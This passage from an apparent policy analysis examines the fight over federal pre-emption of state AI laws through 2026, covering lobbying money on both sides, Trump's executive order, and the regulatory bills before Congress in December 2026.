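In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, instead blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation and traced much of their money to a few donors, of which Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

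Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage the risks. This doesn't answer the claim about money, most of which is on the public record. The weak part of Sacks's charge is the claim that the funding shaped public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the campaign had created the public's fears, they would probably match the donors' fears more closely. China also differs from the United States in too many other ways for one poll to isolate the effect of a few donors.

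Industry money is at least as easy to document. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In New York, the American Innovators Network, a trade group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other bills, as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found in public records.

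These sums paid for elections, lobbying and advertisements, and most of the money appeared after the Senate vote. They are not evidence that anyone bought Thierer's proposal, since he had argued for a general freedom to innovate in a 2014 book, long before AI companies were spending heavily on politics. It would be inconsistent to treat funding as proof of control over Open Philanthropy's grantees but excuse R Street because its scholars are sincere, or to do the reverse.

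By October 2026, Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and political funds that favour AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections.

### The idea returns

Thierer testified to Congress again in September 2025, telling a House Judiciary subcommittee that it needed to act promptly on a national framework. On 17 November, reports emerged that House Republican leaders were considering putting pre-emption in the annual defence bill, and Trump endorsed the idea the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Congress left pre-emption out of the bill.

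Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he used other kinds of pressure. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on that list could lose some of their remaining BEAD money, an idea Cruz had put forward in June. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would pre-empt conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety.

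The pressure may have had the opposite of the effect he intended. In May 2026, after Illinois passed an AI bill, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that opponents of regulation had spent a year preventing the federal government from governing AI, and that states had done it instead.

By then the supporters of pre-emption had started offering something in return. In June Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years as part of a federal framework, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal" and said it relied on federal safeguards that did not yet exist, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting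 state regulation*. Senate negotiators went further in September, with a draft that would override state laws but give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to set a "strong floor" and let states go beyond it. The signers included the Institute for Family Studies and two former sponsors of SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. The state legislatures had asked for the same arrangement in May 2025.

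### Influence after a 99–1 defeat

The idea's return within five months of losing by 98 votes is weak evidence of R Street's influence. The idea must have had support that the vote did not measure, but that support was mostly for pre-emption, which Trump, the companies and many Republicans wanted for their own reasons. They would have kept trying whether or not Thierer had published anything.

The part of the plan that most clearly came from Thierer was the idea of pausing state AI laws before Congress had agreed on federal rules. The Senate rejected that, and both main drafts of 2026 dropped it and paired pre-emption with a federal framework. Thierer had little reason to object, because his April 2025 letter had called comprehensive pre-emption the best option and the pause a way around Congress's inability to agree.

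R Street probably influenced what Republicans tried in May 2025 and helped give them a respectable argument for it. In John Kingdon's terms, this was influence over the agenda, but Thierer had little power over the decision that followed. The pause may even have hurt his cause. Its lack of federal protections united state officials, parents' groups, musicians and Bannon's listeners against it, and some of them might have accepted a national law with real duties for AI companies.

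### The position in December 2026

Three main proposals for regulating advanced AI were before Congress in early December, and none would pre-empt stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If one of them passed, California could keep the parts of SB 53 that were stricter than the federal rules.

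Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The three bills don't address pre-emption, which partly reflects who wrote them. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of them.

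Pre-emption could still return before the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats take control. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks after the election. By December, Trahan was sponsoring the third proposal, a revised FRONTIER Act with no bar on state laws, although she had backed a three-year bar in June. She was still talking to Obernolte, who had led the original version with her, but he had not formally joined the new one.
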